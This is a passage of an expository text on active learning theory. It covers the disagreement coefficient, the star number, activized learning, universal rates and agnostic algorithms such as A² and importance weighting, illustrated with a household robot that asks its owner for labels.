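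In the middle range, the difficult distributions are lopsided. Nearly all the situations can lie in a compact core on one side of the origin, balanced by a few very distant ones on the other side. Boundaries through the origin can then cut thin caps off the edge of the core. After a change of coordinates, the core looks like a solid ball with d − 1 dimensions, and the boundaries look like arbitrary flat cuts through it. A rule that mislabels one cap of probability r has a small error, but such caps exist all around the edge and together form a shell whose probability is of order r^(2/d). Dividing this by r gives the exponent in the list.

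A distribution that is symmetric about the origin can't be lopsided in this way, and its θ stays logarithmic down to s = −1/d.

These are worst cases, and a particular heavy-tailed distribution may have a small θ. But for the middle range, Sharma also proves that any learner that must fix the size of its pool in advance needs a label count of this order in the worst case. A learner with an unlimited pool can avoid this, as with the halfspaces in the first section.

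### What the learner can find out about θ

CAL never uses θ, so the user can run it without knowing θ. Predicting how many labels CAL will need is harder, because θ depends on the distribution and on the unknown rule h*.

The distribution is the easier part. Distances and disagreement regions don't involve the owner's answers, so for any candidate rule h, the learner can in principle estimate the ratio P(DIS(B(h, r)))/r from unlabelled situations. What it can't tell is which candidate is h*. It could use the largest θ over all candidates, but for intervals that is 1/ε, even though most intervals are much easier to learn. (Taking the worst case over distributions as well gives the star number, which the next section uses.)

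The owner's answers can narrow the range of possible values for θ. If the owner has allowed vacuuming at 9 a.m. and at noon, every interval consistent with those answers includes the three hours between them, so θ is at most 8. The learner can then usefully predict how many more labels the task will need.

Jamieson writes that for larger classes, calculating θ even for a known target is often impossible outside very nice cases, such as uniform distributions with symmetric geometry. Researchers often settle for proving that θ is finite. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv summarize two general results for linear separators in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*. If the distribution has a density, θ(ε) grows more slowly than 1/ε, so CAL eventually has some advantage over passive learning. If the density is also bounded, has bounded support, and is continuous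 at some point of that support on the true boundary, θ stays bounded. Neither result gives a value for θ, because its size still depends on the target.

A learner can also track the disagreement region's probability and count how many answers it takes to halve it each time, but that rate may change. With intervals, for example, the region's probability stays close to 1 until the owner first answers yes, and then the region can shrink to a small part of the day.

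### Counting the answers that matter

Wiener and his co-authors found a quantity that follows CAL's label count more closely than θ does. It is n̂, the size of what they call the version space compression set. This set is the smallest subset of all the situations so far, with their labels, that would leave the same version space on its own. For thresholds, n̂ is at most 2, because only the highest bin labelled 0 and the lowest bin labelled 1 matter. In the run on ten bins, those were the bins at 58% and 61%.

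CAL requests at least n̂ labels, because the labels it requests are enough to determine the version space, and n̂ is the size of the smallest set that does this. The number of requests never goes down during a run, so the largest n̂ reached is also a lower bound on the total.

The upper limit comes from the size of the disagreement region. After m situations, n̂ of them determine the region, and none of the m situations lies inside it. If the region were large, some of the other situations would almost certainly have landed in it. Its probability, which is also the chance that CAL asks about the next situation, is therefore at most about n̂/m, up to a logarithmic factor that Hanneke later removed by using the largest n̂ so far. If n̂ stays roughly constant, adding up these limits over m situations gives about n̂·ln m questions. For thresholds and 1,000 bins, 2·ln 1,000 is 13.8, close to the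 13.6 found earlier.

The upper and lower limits match up to logarithmic factors. The bound based on θ can be much looser, as the authors show with a class of rules that allow k separate intervals, such as k periods when the owner allows vacuuming. If the true periods and the gaps between them all have the same length, d is 2k and θ is about 4k, so θd in CAL's bound is about 8k². But n̂ is at most 4k once there are enough situations, because only the nearest situation on each side of each of the 2k boundaries matters. With ten periods, θd is about 800 and n̂ is at most 40, ignoring the logarithmic factors in the bounds.

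So θ can overstate the number of labels by a factor of about d, but it still reliably indicates whether CAL achieves exponential savings. Wiener and colleagues prove that CAL's label count grows as a power of log(1/ε) exactly when θ(ε) does, provided that d is finite and passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels. When θ grows faster than any power of log(1/ε), even a tighter analysis of CAL could not show exponential savings.

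The paper uses n̂ to analyse rectangles in k dimensions when the features are independent and continuous. If the true rectangle has probability at least p, and the class contains only rectangles that large, then n̂ is at most (8k/p)·ln(8k/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For two features, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 920, and it does not depend on how many situations the learner has seen. Any active learner needs at least on the order of 1/p labels to find the rectangle or k·log(1/ε) to locate its sides, whichever is larger. For a fixed p, the number of labels CAL needs is therefore within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

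Their result for linear separators is weaker. When the situations come from a mixture of Gaussians in k dimensions, with independent features within each Gaussian, CAL needs at most on the order of (log(1/ε))^k labels. This technically counts as exponential savings, but in ten dimensions, ignoring constants, (ln(1/ε))¹⁰ drops below 1/ε only when ε is smaller than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. For some of these mixtures, CAL must make at least on the order of (log m)^((k−1)/2) requests over m situations. In ten dimensions the exponent is 4.5, and with m = 1/ε this lower bound would fall below 1/ε at about ε = 0.00002, again ignoring constants.

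## Checking whether exponential savings are possible

For some hypothesis classes, choosing questions from a pool can't save more than a constant share of the labels. Suppose the robot finds 99 kinds of object on the floor, all equally often. The owner wants it either to tidy everything away or to leave exactly one kind alone. The class therefore has 100 rules. One labels every object 0 ("tidy it away"), and each of the others gives the label 1 ("leave it") to a single kind.

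Let ε = 0.01. Each kind has probability 1/99, which is slightly more than ε, so a rule that is wrong about even one kind isn't accurate enough and the robot has to find the correct rule exactly.

A question about an ordinary object gets the answer 0, which eliminates just one rule. Binary search worked on the bins because labeling the right object always eliminated about half of the remaining thresholds, and no single label does that here. Each label covers only one object, so the robot can't ask "Is the exception among these 50 kinds?" If it could, seven questions of that sort would be enough, because each would halve the list.

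Suppose the robot has asked about n kinds and every answer was 0. If it returns the rule with no exceptions, it will be wrong whenever the exception is one of the 99 − n kinds it skipped. If it guesses one of those kinds instead, it will be wrong whenever the owner has no exception. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) turns this dilemma into a lower bound for every pool learner, including randomized ones. If a learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ when there is no exception, then for at least one possible exception it fails with probability at least (1 − δ)(99 − n)/99. For any δ below 1/3, 49 questions are therefore too few to keep the failure probability within δ. For 95% confidence, the learner needs at least 94 questions.

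A passive learner needs about 295 random labels for the same confidence, because it keeps drawing kinds it has already seen. Choosing the questions therefore saves about two thirds of the labels. The saving is about the same with 999 kinds and ε = 0.001, where the active learner needs 947 labels and the passive one about 3,000. Both counts grow in proportion to 1/ε.

### The star number

With only 99 kinds, the robot could ask about each one and then know every answer. The label count keeps growing with 1/ε only if the class contains the same pattern in every size. The star number s is the size of the largest such pattern. More exactly, it is the largest number of situations x₁, …, x_s for which the class contains a central rule h₀ and rules h₁, …, h_s, where each hᵢ differs from h₀ on xᵢ and on none of the others in the list. The rules may differ in any way on situations outside the list.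 If the class contains patterns of every size, s is infinite.

In the example, the central rule is the one with no exceptions, and s = 99.

Thresholds have star number 2. With a central threshold of 60% and bins at 50% and 70%, lowering the threshold to 45% changes only the first bin's label, and raising it to 75% changes only the second's. The label of a third bin at 80% can't be changed alone, because any threshold high enough to change it also changes the label of the bin at 70%. Wherever the third bin goes, two of the three lie on the same side of the central threshold, and the label of the one farther from the threshold can't be changed alone.

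Intervals have an infinite star number. If the central rule is that the owner never allows vacuuming, then however many separate times of day we choose, the class contains, for each one, a period short enough to include that time and none of the others. The VC dimension of intervals is only 2, so a small d doesn't guarantee a small s. But the star number is never smaller than d, because a class that can label d situations in every possible way can label them all 0, and can also label any one of them 1 and the rest 0.

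Halfspaces in the plane are rules whose boundary is a straight line. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) place the situations on a convex curve, such as an arc of a circle. A line can separate any one of these points from the rest, so each point can be the only exception to a rule that labels them all 0. The curve can hold any number of points, so s is infinite. It is also infinite for halfspaces in higher dimensions and for rectangles.

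The star number becomes finite if the class excludes very small exceptions. Hanneke and Yang consider intervals that cover at least a fraction w of the day, and let them start before the day begins or end after it. They show that s is then at least 2/w, rounded down, and at most 2 more than that. If every period lasts at least an hour, s is between 48 and 50. The times in the pattern can be just over half an hour apart, because an hour-long period centred on one of them still misses its neighbours. With a minimum of 15 minutes, s is between 192 and 194.

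### What the star number determines

Suppose that the distribution and the target are the least favourable ones for the learner. Hanneke and Yang prove that in the realizable case, up to constant factors, the best possible pool learner needs at least

max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, log(min(1/ε, N)) }

labels, where N is the number of rules in the class, and at most

min{ s, d/ε, sd/log s } · log(1/ε).

The bounds hold for ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3, and any logarithm below 1 counts as 1.

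Worst-case exponential savings are possible exactly when the star number s is finite. In that case, s·log(1/ε) labels are enough for every distribution and every target. If s is infinite, the lower bound is 1/ε, the same growth as in passive learning.

The first term of the lower bound comes from the argument about the 99 objects, with each situation in the star pattern equally likely. The other two terms come from counting answers. A learner that gets n answers, each 0 or 1, can tell apart at most 2ⁿ targets, so it needs enough answers to separate all the rules that are too far apart to substitute for one another.

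The upper bound uses n̂ from the previous section, the size of the smallest set of labelled situations that leaves the same version space as all m of them. If we drop any situation from that set, some eliminated rule comes back. This rule agrees with the target on the rest of the set and differs from it on the dropped situation. The set is therefore a star pattern with the target at its centre, so n̂ is at most s. This turns the earlier limit of about n̂·ln m questions into about s·ln m.

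This means that CAL is close to the best possible pool learner in the worst case. Hanneke and Yang show that its label count is at most min(s, d/ε), up to logarithmic factors. A more selective choice from the pool can improve on this by at most a factor of d and some logarithms. (Synthesised queries escape the bound for halfspaces in the plane, as Wang and Dughmi explain, but not for intervals.)

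Neither bound contains δ, because a learner can get more confidence from more unlabelled situations. In the first threshold example, raising the confidence to 95% tripled the pool but added only two questions.

Over all distributions and targets, the largest value of the disagreement coefficient θ(ε) is min(s, 1/ε), where s is the star number. With the 99 objects this maximum is 99, because no two exceptions overlap. For thresholds it is 2, the value found in the previous section. For intervals it is 1/ε, which θ(ε) reaches when the owner never allows vacuuming.

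Several other measures have the same worst case. One of them, the teaching dimension, is the number of labelled examples that a teacher who knows the target must show to settle every label in a pool. For a pool of m situations, the hardest target takes min(s, m) examples. If s is infinite, even the teacher may have to label the whole pool.

### Favourable distributions

Some distributions are easy even when the star number is infinite. In three or more dimensions, linear separators through the origin have an infinite star number, because points on a small circle on the sphere form the same pattern as points on a curve in the plane. But when situations are spread evenly over the sphere, θ is only of order √d, and CAL achieves exponential savings for every target.

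These results are compatible because the lower bound puts all the probability on the points of the star pattern. On an evenly covered sphere, those points have probability zero, and a rule that changes the label of one of them also changes the labels of many other situations. The learner can detect the rule by asking about any of those situations.

### Favourable targets

Even among intervals, some targets are much easier than the worst one. Suppose the owner allows vacuuming during a single period that covers a tenth of the day, and let ε = 0.001. As before, the robot asks about random times until the owner says yes, which here takes 10 questions on average. It then has to find a threshold at each end of the period. With a large enough pool, about 10 questions per end locate each threshold to within 0.0005 of a day.

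The total is about 30 labels. A passive learner that returns the shortest period consistent with its labels needs about 2,000 to reach an average error of 0.001. To be about 95% sure of finding the period, the robot should allow for 30 random questions instead of 10, which brings the total to about 50 labels.

The table gives the average number of labels for other targets. The robot returns "never" unless it has found an allowed time.

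| Share of the day allowed | Random labels to find it | Total for ε = 0.001 | Total for ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 520 | 540 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,040 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, making ε a thousand times smaller adds only 20 labels. But for any ε, finding a period slightly longer than ε takes about 1/ε labels. A period shorter than ε takes none, because "never" is already accurate enough. So the label count grows with log(1/ε) for each fixed target, but no single formula of that kind covers all targets.

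*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) analyses a version of this method with a fixed label budget. The learner uses half the budget on random times and returns "never" if the owner rejects them all. Otherwise it uses the rest for the two binary searches. For a period covering a fraction w of the day, Hanneke's bound includes the term (2/w)·ln(1/ε), which is 138 labels for w = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. This is more than 30 because the bound is on the average error over all runs, including those where the learner misses the period. Some dependence on 1/w is unavoidable, and the learner doesn't know w.

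### Reaching an accuracy and certifying it

The zeros in the table are correct, but the robot can't tell whether they apply. If the owner never allows vacuuming, a robot that starts with "never" has zero error before it asks anything. To prove that its error is at most 0.001, it has to rule out every allowed period longer than a thousandth of the day, which takes about 1,000 evenly spaced "no" labels. If it checks random times instead, it needs about 3,000 labels to be 95% sure.

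Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008), in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, defined these counts separately. For the certified count, the learner must return a rule and an upper limit on its error, and with probability at least 1 − δ the limit must be correct and no larger than ε. For the uncertified count, the rule's error only has to be at most ε. In passive learning the two counts are usually the same up to a constant, but in active learning they can be very different.

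CAL's label counts in the previous section include the labels needed to certify the result, because CAL stops only when the disagreement region is small. The 30 labels for a tenth of the day also certify the result. Once the owner has said yes to a time, every surviving interval contains that time, and the narrowing gaps at the two ends limit the error. For targets like "never", the learner may have the right rule but be unable to certify it, because it can't exclude the exceptions.

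Suppose the robot picks 50 random times of day, asks whether each is allowed, and gets a no every time. If the owner in fact allows 15 minutes a day, this would still happen about 59% of the time. "Never" would then have an error of about 0.01, but the robot would have the same answers as if the error were zero.

### Better than passive learning for every target

Balcan and colleagues show that active learning beats passive learning much more widely than the star number suggests when no certificate is required. For any class with finite VC dimension and any fixed distribution, there is an active learner whose label count grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε tends to zero, for every target.

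Generalising the trick of returning "never" by default gives exponential savings for many classes. The procedure divides the class into simpler subclasses and runs a separate learner on each, with its own share of the label budget. Each learner returns a rule. For every pair of these rules, the procedure requests labels for situations on which the two differ and counts each rule's mistakes. It keeps the rule whose highest count in any comparison is lowest.

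For intervals, one subclass holds only "never" and the other holds all the real periods. For several periods a day, each number of periods has its own subclass. The method also works for linear separators that don't pass through the origin, if situations are spread evenly over a sphere. θ is then of order √d/λ, where λ is the probability of the smaller side. A separator that cuts off only a tiny cap therefore takes many labels to learn, for the same reason that a very short interval does.

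The constants can be very large. If the rules in a class can be listed one after another, the number of labels this method needs doesn't depend on ε. But for the tenth rule on the list, the bound at 95% confidence is 96,400 labels.

Finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee exponential savings, even for a fixed target. Balcan and colleagues construct a counterexample with d = 1, in which the situations are the nodes of an infinite tree. Each rule assigns 1 to the nodes along one path and 0 to all others. To follow the path down a level, the learner has to find the one child labelled 1, as in the problem of the 99 objects. Each node's number of children grows so fast with depth that, for some arbitrarily small values of ε, the learner needs on the order of 1/√ε labels. In other versions of the tree, the number of labels needed is as close to 1/ε as desired.

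### Activized learning

The general method of Balcan and colleagues must be designed for a known distribution. Hanneke removes this requirement with an activizer, a procedure that turns any passive learner into an active one. The active learner's label count must grow strictly more slowly than the passive learner's for every target and distribution, except where the passive learner already needs only a power of log(1/ε) labels or never reaches the required accuracy. Hanneke constructs an activizer for every class of finite VC dimension in the realizable case.

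Querying by disagreement alone saves no labels when the owner never allows vacuuming. Hanneke proves that a basic disagreement-based method works as an activizer only if the disagreement region shrinks to probability zero for every target and distribution.

The remedy is to infer labels from only some of the surviving rules. Suppose the owner has rejected every time the robot has asked about, including 3:00 and 3:20 p.m., and the robot hasn't asked about any time in between. The robot picks 3:10 at random and divides the surviving rules into those that allow vacuuming at 3:10 and those that don't. Every rule in the first group allows vacuuming only between 3:00 and 3:20, so the robot infers that all other times are forbidden and asks only about those 20 minutes.

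The inferred label is wrong if the owner actually allows vacuuming from 7:00 to 7:10 in the evening and the robot hasn't found that out yet. But for any fixed period, the robot very likely finds an allowed time if it starts with enough random questions, and then it never makes this mistake. For more complex classes, the robot may have to divide the rules again at further situations, but never more than d times.

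Hanneke points out that the uncertified count is useful for designing algorithms but not for deciding how many labels to request in a particular application. The activizer's advantage may appear only after a number of labels that depends on the unknown target, and the learner can't tell when it has reached that point.

### Four possible rates

The star number theorem is a uniform guarantee, meaning that one set of constants has to work for every distribution and target. A universal guarantee also uses the same learner for all of them, but its constants may depend on the distribution and target. In *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) find every possible rate under universal guarantees. They measure how fast the average error falls with the number of labels n, for learners that fix the size of the pool in advance. If the error falls like e⁻ⁿ, the number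 of labels needed to reach error ε grows like log(1/ε).

| Example of a class | Best active rate | Best passive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on whole numbers | as fast as desired | e⁻ⁿ |
| Thresholds or intervals on a continuous line | e⁻ⁿ | 1/n |
| Halfspaces in two or more dimensions | faster than 1/n, but possibly only just | 1/n |
| All possible rules on an infinite set | can be arbitrarily slow | can be arbitrarily slow |

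Every class falls into one of these four groups, and active learning has an advantage in all but the last. Intervals change the most from the uniform results, moving from a rate of 1/n to e⁻ⁿ. The 1/w labels needed to find the period are now part of the constant.

The second and third groups differ in whether star patterns can recur without end. Hanneke and colleagues define an infinite star tree, in which each star pattern leads to a larger one among the rules that still fit, whichever exception is the real one. Intervals have no such tree, because once the learner has found an allowed time, only two threshold problems remain, with a combined star number of 4. Halfspaces do have one, so under some distributions the learner keeps facing new searches.

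This is consistent with the exponential savings for separators on an evenly covered sphere, because that result is for one distribution, while the third row of the table has to hold for every distribution. Hanneke and colleagues left open whether the same four groups apply if the learner knows the distribution.

A guarantee is useful for planning a label budget if the user can work out its constants in advance. A finite star number gives a bound for any distribution and target. CAL's bound with θ depends on both, but CAL gives the user a way to tell when to stop. The three results that improve on passive learning without a certificate have constants that depend on the unknown target, so they can't show that 50 or even 5,000 labels will be enough.

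### A short test for a hypothesis class

One can check a class by starting with its simplest rule, often one that gives every situation the same label. The next step is to build a list of situations such that, for each one, some rule in the class changes its label and no other label on the list. The star number is the length of the longest such list, over all choices of starting rule. If the list can grow without limit, some distribution and target will require on the order of 1/ε labels. This is usually the case for classes that allow small, independent exceptions.

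The training program that CAL uses can carry out part of the test. A tester labels a sample of situations with the central rule, flips each label on its own, and runs the program on the whole sample after each flip to see whether some rule still fits. The situations whose flipped labels can be fitted form a star pattern, so the star number is at least the number of these situations. It could be higher, because another central rule or sample might give a larger pattern.

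The test can also miss exceptions to "never" if the sample is too dense. If every period lasts at least an hour and the sampled times are a minute apart, no rule can allow just one of them, so the test finds no exceptions. If the times are 31 minutes apart, a rule can allow any one of them alone, so the test finds that each can be an exception. The test is therefore worth repeating on thinned-out samples.

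If the star number is large or infinite, the next step is to estimate how probable the exceptions are. Exceptions with probability below ε don't have to be found, and one with probability 0.1 takes only about 10 random labels to find. It may also be reasonable to exclude very small exceptions from the class, as the one-hour minimum does. For intervals, one known positive example helps even more. If the owner tells the robot one time when vacuuming is fine, the star number of the remaining rules is 4, and the robot can start locating the interval's two ends right away.

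## Querying when labels are noisy or no hypothesis is perfect

If no rule in the class is perfect, even the best one may do badly on the situations the learner asks about. In the earlier food-scraps example, the owner's thresholds are 30% for food bins and 60% for the rest, but each of the robot's rules applies one threshold to every bin. Suppose one bin in five holds food, and fill levels are spread evenly between 0% and 100% for both kinds of bin. A threshold of 60% is wrong only about food bins between 30% and 60% full, so its error is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A threshold of 30% is wrong only about the other bins in that range, so its error is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. No single threshold does better than 60%, so β = 0.06.

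Suppose the robot spends its mornings in the kitchen, and its first ten questions are all about food bins between 30% and 60% full. The 30% threshold matches all ten of the owner's answers, and the 60% threshold matches none. The owner answered truthfully each time, so repeating the questions wouldn't help.

In the realizable case, the robot can choose its questions freely, because a rule that gets even one label wrong can't be the correct one. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, say that losing this freedom is the main new difficulty when labels are noisy or no rule is perfect, because error rates on hand-picked questions can rank the rules in the wrong order.

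### Removing rules with confidence bounds

Their algorithm, A², keeps a candidate set, which at first is the whole class. Unlike the version space, this set can include rules that got some labels wrong. A² works in rounds:

1. Find the disagreement region R of the candidates.
2. Draw random situations from the pool, discard those outside R, and request labels for the rest.
3. Work out each candidate's error rate on these labels, and from that a lower and an upper bound on its true error rate inside R.
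4. Remove every candidate whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
5. If the remaining candidates disagree on less than half of R, start a new round with the smaller region and fresh labels. Otherwise, go back to step 2 and add more labels.

A² stops once the probability of R, multiplied by the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound, is at most ε. It then returns the candidate with the smallest upper bound.

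Let h* now be the best rule in the class. A² never removes h* as long as the bounds hold. The lower bound for h* is at most its true error rate in R, which is no higher than any other candidate's true error rate there. Each candidate's true rate is at most its upper bound, so the lower bound for h* can't be above any of the upper bounds.

This argument needs h* to be the best candidate inside R as well as overall. To see that it is, split a candidate's error into two parts:

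err(h) = P(R) · err(h | R) + (1 − P(R)) · err(h | outside R).

All the candidates give the same labels outside R, so they make the same mistakes there and the second part is the same for all of them. It cancels when we compare two candidates:

err(h) − err(h′) = P(R) · (err(h | R) − err(h′ | R)).

Suppose the remaining candidates are the thresholds from 50% to 70%, so R has probability 0.2. All of them wrongly leave the food bins between 30% and 50%, which adds 0.04 to each candidate's error. Inside R, the 60% threshold is wrong about 10% of bins and the 70% threshold about 60%. Multiplying this difference of 0.5 by R's probability gives 0.1, which is also the difference between their overall errors of 0.06 and 0.16.

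The difference is five times as large inside R as overall, so the robot needs far fewer labels to detect it. The robot also never has to measure the 0.04. Balcan and her co-authors note that A² can sometimes find a nearly best rule with fewer labels than it would take to measure that rule's error.

### One removal, and the rounds that follow

Let the class contain 100 thresholds, at 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. In the first round R contains every bin, and the robot requests labels for 500 random bins. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, there is a 97.5% chance that all 100 true error rates are within 0.095 of their sample rates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the sample rates equal the true ones.

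The 60% threshold has an error rate of 0.06 and the smallest upper bound, 0.155. The robot removes the 80% threshold, which has an error rate of 0.26, because its lower bound of 0.165 is above 0.155. The 75% threshold stays because its lower bound is only 0.115, although its error rate is also much higher than the best. By the same test, the robot removes every threshold below 30% or above 78%.

The table continues the example with 500 new labels in each round. The guarantee is an upper bound on how far the returned threshold's error exceeds β, with 95% confidence over the whole run. The last column gives the number of random labels a passive learner needs for the same guarantee, calculated from the same inequality.

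| Round | Probability of R | Thresholds left | Guarantee | Labels so far | Passive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30–78% | 0.19 | 500 | 460 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 45–69% | 0.093 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 53–64% | 0.047 | 1,500 | 7,700 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 57–62% | 0.021 | 2,000 | 37,000 |

A² saves no labels in the first round, when it queries at random, but by the fourth round it has used about one-nineteenth as many labels as the passive learner.

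This example is favourable because food bins make up a fifth of the bins at every level, so the best threshold classifies at least 80% of the bins in R correctly, however small R gets. If its mistakes were concentrated near 60%, it might do little better than guessing once R was small, and the robot would then struggle to tell it from nearby thresholds.

Balcan and her colleagues prove that this can't happen if β is small enough compared with ε. For thresholds, they require β to be below ε/16. As long as R has probability at least ε, the best threshold's error rate inside R is at most 1/16, even if all its mistakes fall there. Any threshold that differs from it on a quarter of R or more has an error rate of at least 3/16 inside R. The number of labels needed to tell these two error rates apart doesn't depend on the size of R, and removing all such thresholds at least halves R. The total number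 of labels therefore grows roughly with log(1/ε), as in the realizable case. For linear separators with data spread uniformly over a sphere, they prove a similar result when β is below ε/(16√d).

If β is larger than ε, the halving is guaranteed to continue only until R has probability of order β. To finish, A² has to measure differences of about ε/β inside R, which takes on the order of β²/ε² labels.

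A² also never needs more than about twice as many labels as a passive learner that uses the same bounds. Each time R halves, A² can tolerate twice the imprecision inside it, so it needs at most half as many labels as before, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. For passive learners that assume nothing about β, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) shows that the best possible label count is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². A² matches this in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

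### Fitting the data twice

A² discards its labels at the start of each round, and its original form must track the candidates explicitly, which is impractical for large classes. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) avoids both problems by adapting the two-run test that CAL can use. In the agnostic case, there may be no rule that fits the record with either label added, so the new method compares how well rules can fit the record with each label.

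The method keeps one list of situations with inferred labels and another with requested labels. When a new situation x arrives, it takes these steps:

1. Force the label of x to be 0. Among the rules that give x this label and match every inferred label, find the one with the fewest mistakes on the requested labels.
2. Do the same with the label of x forced to be 1.
3. Work out both rules' error rates over the two lists together.
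4. If one rule's error rate is higher by more than a threshold Δ, infer the label that the other rule gives x. If no rule meets the conditions for one of the labels, infer the other label. Otherwise, request the label.

At the end, it returns the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the requested labels while matching all the inferred ones.

The threshold Δ allows for sampling error. After n situations, it equals b² + b(√e₀ + √e₁), where e₀ and e₁ are the two error rates and b² is of order (d log n)/n. Δ therefore shrinks as n grows.

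Suppose the robot has seen 3,000 bins, the sample error rates again match the true ones, and δ = 0.05. The next bin is 90% full. With the label forced to 1 ("empty it"), the best fit is the 60% threshold, with an error rate of 0.06. With the label forced to 0, the threshold has to be above 90%, so the error rate is at least 0.36. The gap of 0.30 exceeds Δ, which is 0.24 here, so the robot infers that it should empty the bin. For a bin that is 75% full, the gap is 0.15 and Δ is 0.21, so it asks for the label. At this stage it asks only about bins between roughly 25% and 83% full.

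### Why the mixed record works as a random sample

The requested labels alone are a biased sample, because the method chose which ones to request, and the inferred labels may be wrong. Dasgupta and his co-authors prove that the learner can still compare two rules as if the combined record were a random sample with true labels, as long as both rules match all the inferred labels.

Suppose the robot has inferred labels for 600 of 1,000 bins and requested the other 400. On the requested labels, rule A makes 50 mistakes and rule B makes 90. Both rules match all the inferred labels, so their error rates over all 1,000 recorded labels are 0.05 and 0.09.

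If the owner labelled the other 600 bins too, some of the inferred labels might be wrong, say 30 of them. A and B agree on these bins, so both would make the same 30 mistakes. Their error rates would rise to 0.08 and 0.12, but the difference would still be 0.04. The 1,000 bins with the owner's labels are a true random sample, so the usual bounds apply to that difference. The 30 shared mistakes don't appear in the record, so we can't calculate either rule's own error rate from it.

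This works only if h* matches every inferred label, so that the learner never rules it out. Suppose h* has matched them so far, and the robot is about to infer that a bin's label is 1 although h* gives it a 0. Then h* was one of the rules allowed in the run that forced a 0, so it made at least as many mistakes as the best rule in that run. It was therefore worse than the best rule in the other run by more than sampling error can explain. But then the other rule really would have a lower error than h*, which contradicts the choice of h* as the best rule. (The proof has to do a little more work because Δ depends on the error rates.)

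An inferred label therefore predicts the label h* assigns, which may not be the one the owner wants. In the food example, the robot will eventually infer "leave it" for every bin at 35%, including those with food scraps. These labels are correct for finding the best single threshold, but they are a poor record of what the owner wants.

### The label counts

In the agnostic case, the disagreement coefficient θ is measured around h* only over radii r of at least β + ε, so it is never more than 1/(β + ε). The table gives each count without constants or further logarithmic factors, along with its value for d = 10, θ = 2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, using natural logarithms. The A² row follows from a bound in Hanneke's 2011 paper.

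| Method | Number of labels | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | βd/ε² + d/ε | 11,000 |
| A² | θ²d(β²/ε² + log(1/ε)) | 4,200 |
| Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni | θd(β²/ε² + log²(1/ε)) | 2,400 |

The factor θ² in the A² bound comes from the size of the region where the nearly best rules disagree. Two rules with error near β can differ on at most about 2β of situations, so this region has probability of order θβ. To get within ε of the best error overall, A² has to measure differences of about ε/(θβ) inside the region. This takes d(θβ/ε)² labels, where d is the flexibility of the class.

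The label count for the newer method is the sum of its probabilities of requesting each label. Dasgupta and his co-authors show that, after n situations, the method requests the next label with probability at most of order θ(β + b²). It needs as many situations as a passive learner, which is about βd/ε² when β is larger than ε. Over that many situations, the θβ terms add up to about θdβ²/ε² and the θb² terms to about θd·log²(1/ε).

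The improvement from θ² to θ depends on the form of Δ. Error rates close to zero vary less from sample to sample, and Δ accounts for this, whereas the simple bounds used for A² don't. The authors suggest that A² might also improve to θ with bounds of this kind. With a cruder Δ, proportional to 1/√n, the number of label requests would grow with the square root of the number of situations instead of its logarithm, even if the labels were perfect.

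When β is well above ε, the newer method's leading term is θβ times the passive one, or a fifth in the example. With the same β and ε, the saving almost disappears for linear separators when situations are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions. The rules within distance 0.11 of h* then disagree about nearly every situation, so θ is about 9 and the leading term is about nine tenths of the passive one. The method never uses more labels than the number of situations it is given, so in the worst case it needs about as many labels as passive learning.

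Dasgupta and his colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 10,000 points. In a run with intervals and 10% of the labels flipped at random, it requested 2,141 labels. Early requests were spread over the whole range, and later ones gathered around the two ends of the true interval. With thresholds, the method saved many more labels when they flipped labels at random everywhere than when they concentrated the noise near the threshold, where the learner requests most of its labels.

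The method is harder to run on complex classes because it has to find the rule with the fewest mistakes, and for many classes no efficient program can do this. Practical training programs minimise a smoother measure of error instead, and the guarantees don't cover those programs.

The agnostic theory began with these two algorithms, and later work has improved their leading terms. Hanneke's 2025 algorithm removes θ from the leading term for every class, although a lower bound shows that β²/ε² cannot be removed.

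### Importance weighting

Both algorithms can determine which of two rules is better without estimating how often either is wrong. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) also gives unbiased estimates of the error rates. For each situation, the learner chooses a probability p and requests the label with that probability. It gives each label it receives a weight of 1/p. A rule's mistake on that situation therefore adds 1/p to its error count with probability p, and nothing otherwise, so on average the mistake counts once. The estimates are unbiased for any p above zero.

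Suppose the robot sees 1,000 bins, of which 200 are near its current threshold. It asks about all 200, and about each of the other 800 with probability 0.1, so it requests about 280 labels. Suppose also that a rule gets 40 of the near bins and 80 of the others wrong, an error rate of 12%. The robot finds all 40 mistakes near the threshold and about 8 of the other 80. Without weights, it would estimate the error rate as 48/280, or 17%. With weights, each of the 8 counts ten times, and the estimate is (40 + 80)/1,000, or 12%.

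However, the estimate has a larger variance. The robot won't always find 8 of the distant mistakes, and each one it finds moves the estimate by a percentage point. It usually finds between 5 and 11, which gives estimates from 9% to 15%. When random variation in which bins turn up is included, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points. With 280 labels chosen at random, it would be 1.9 points, so the selective questions are worse than random ones for measuring this rule's error.

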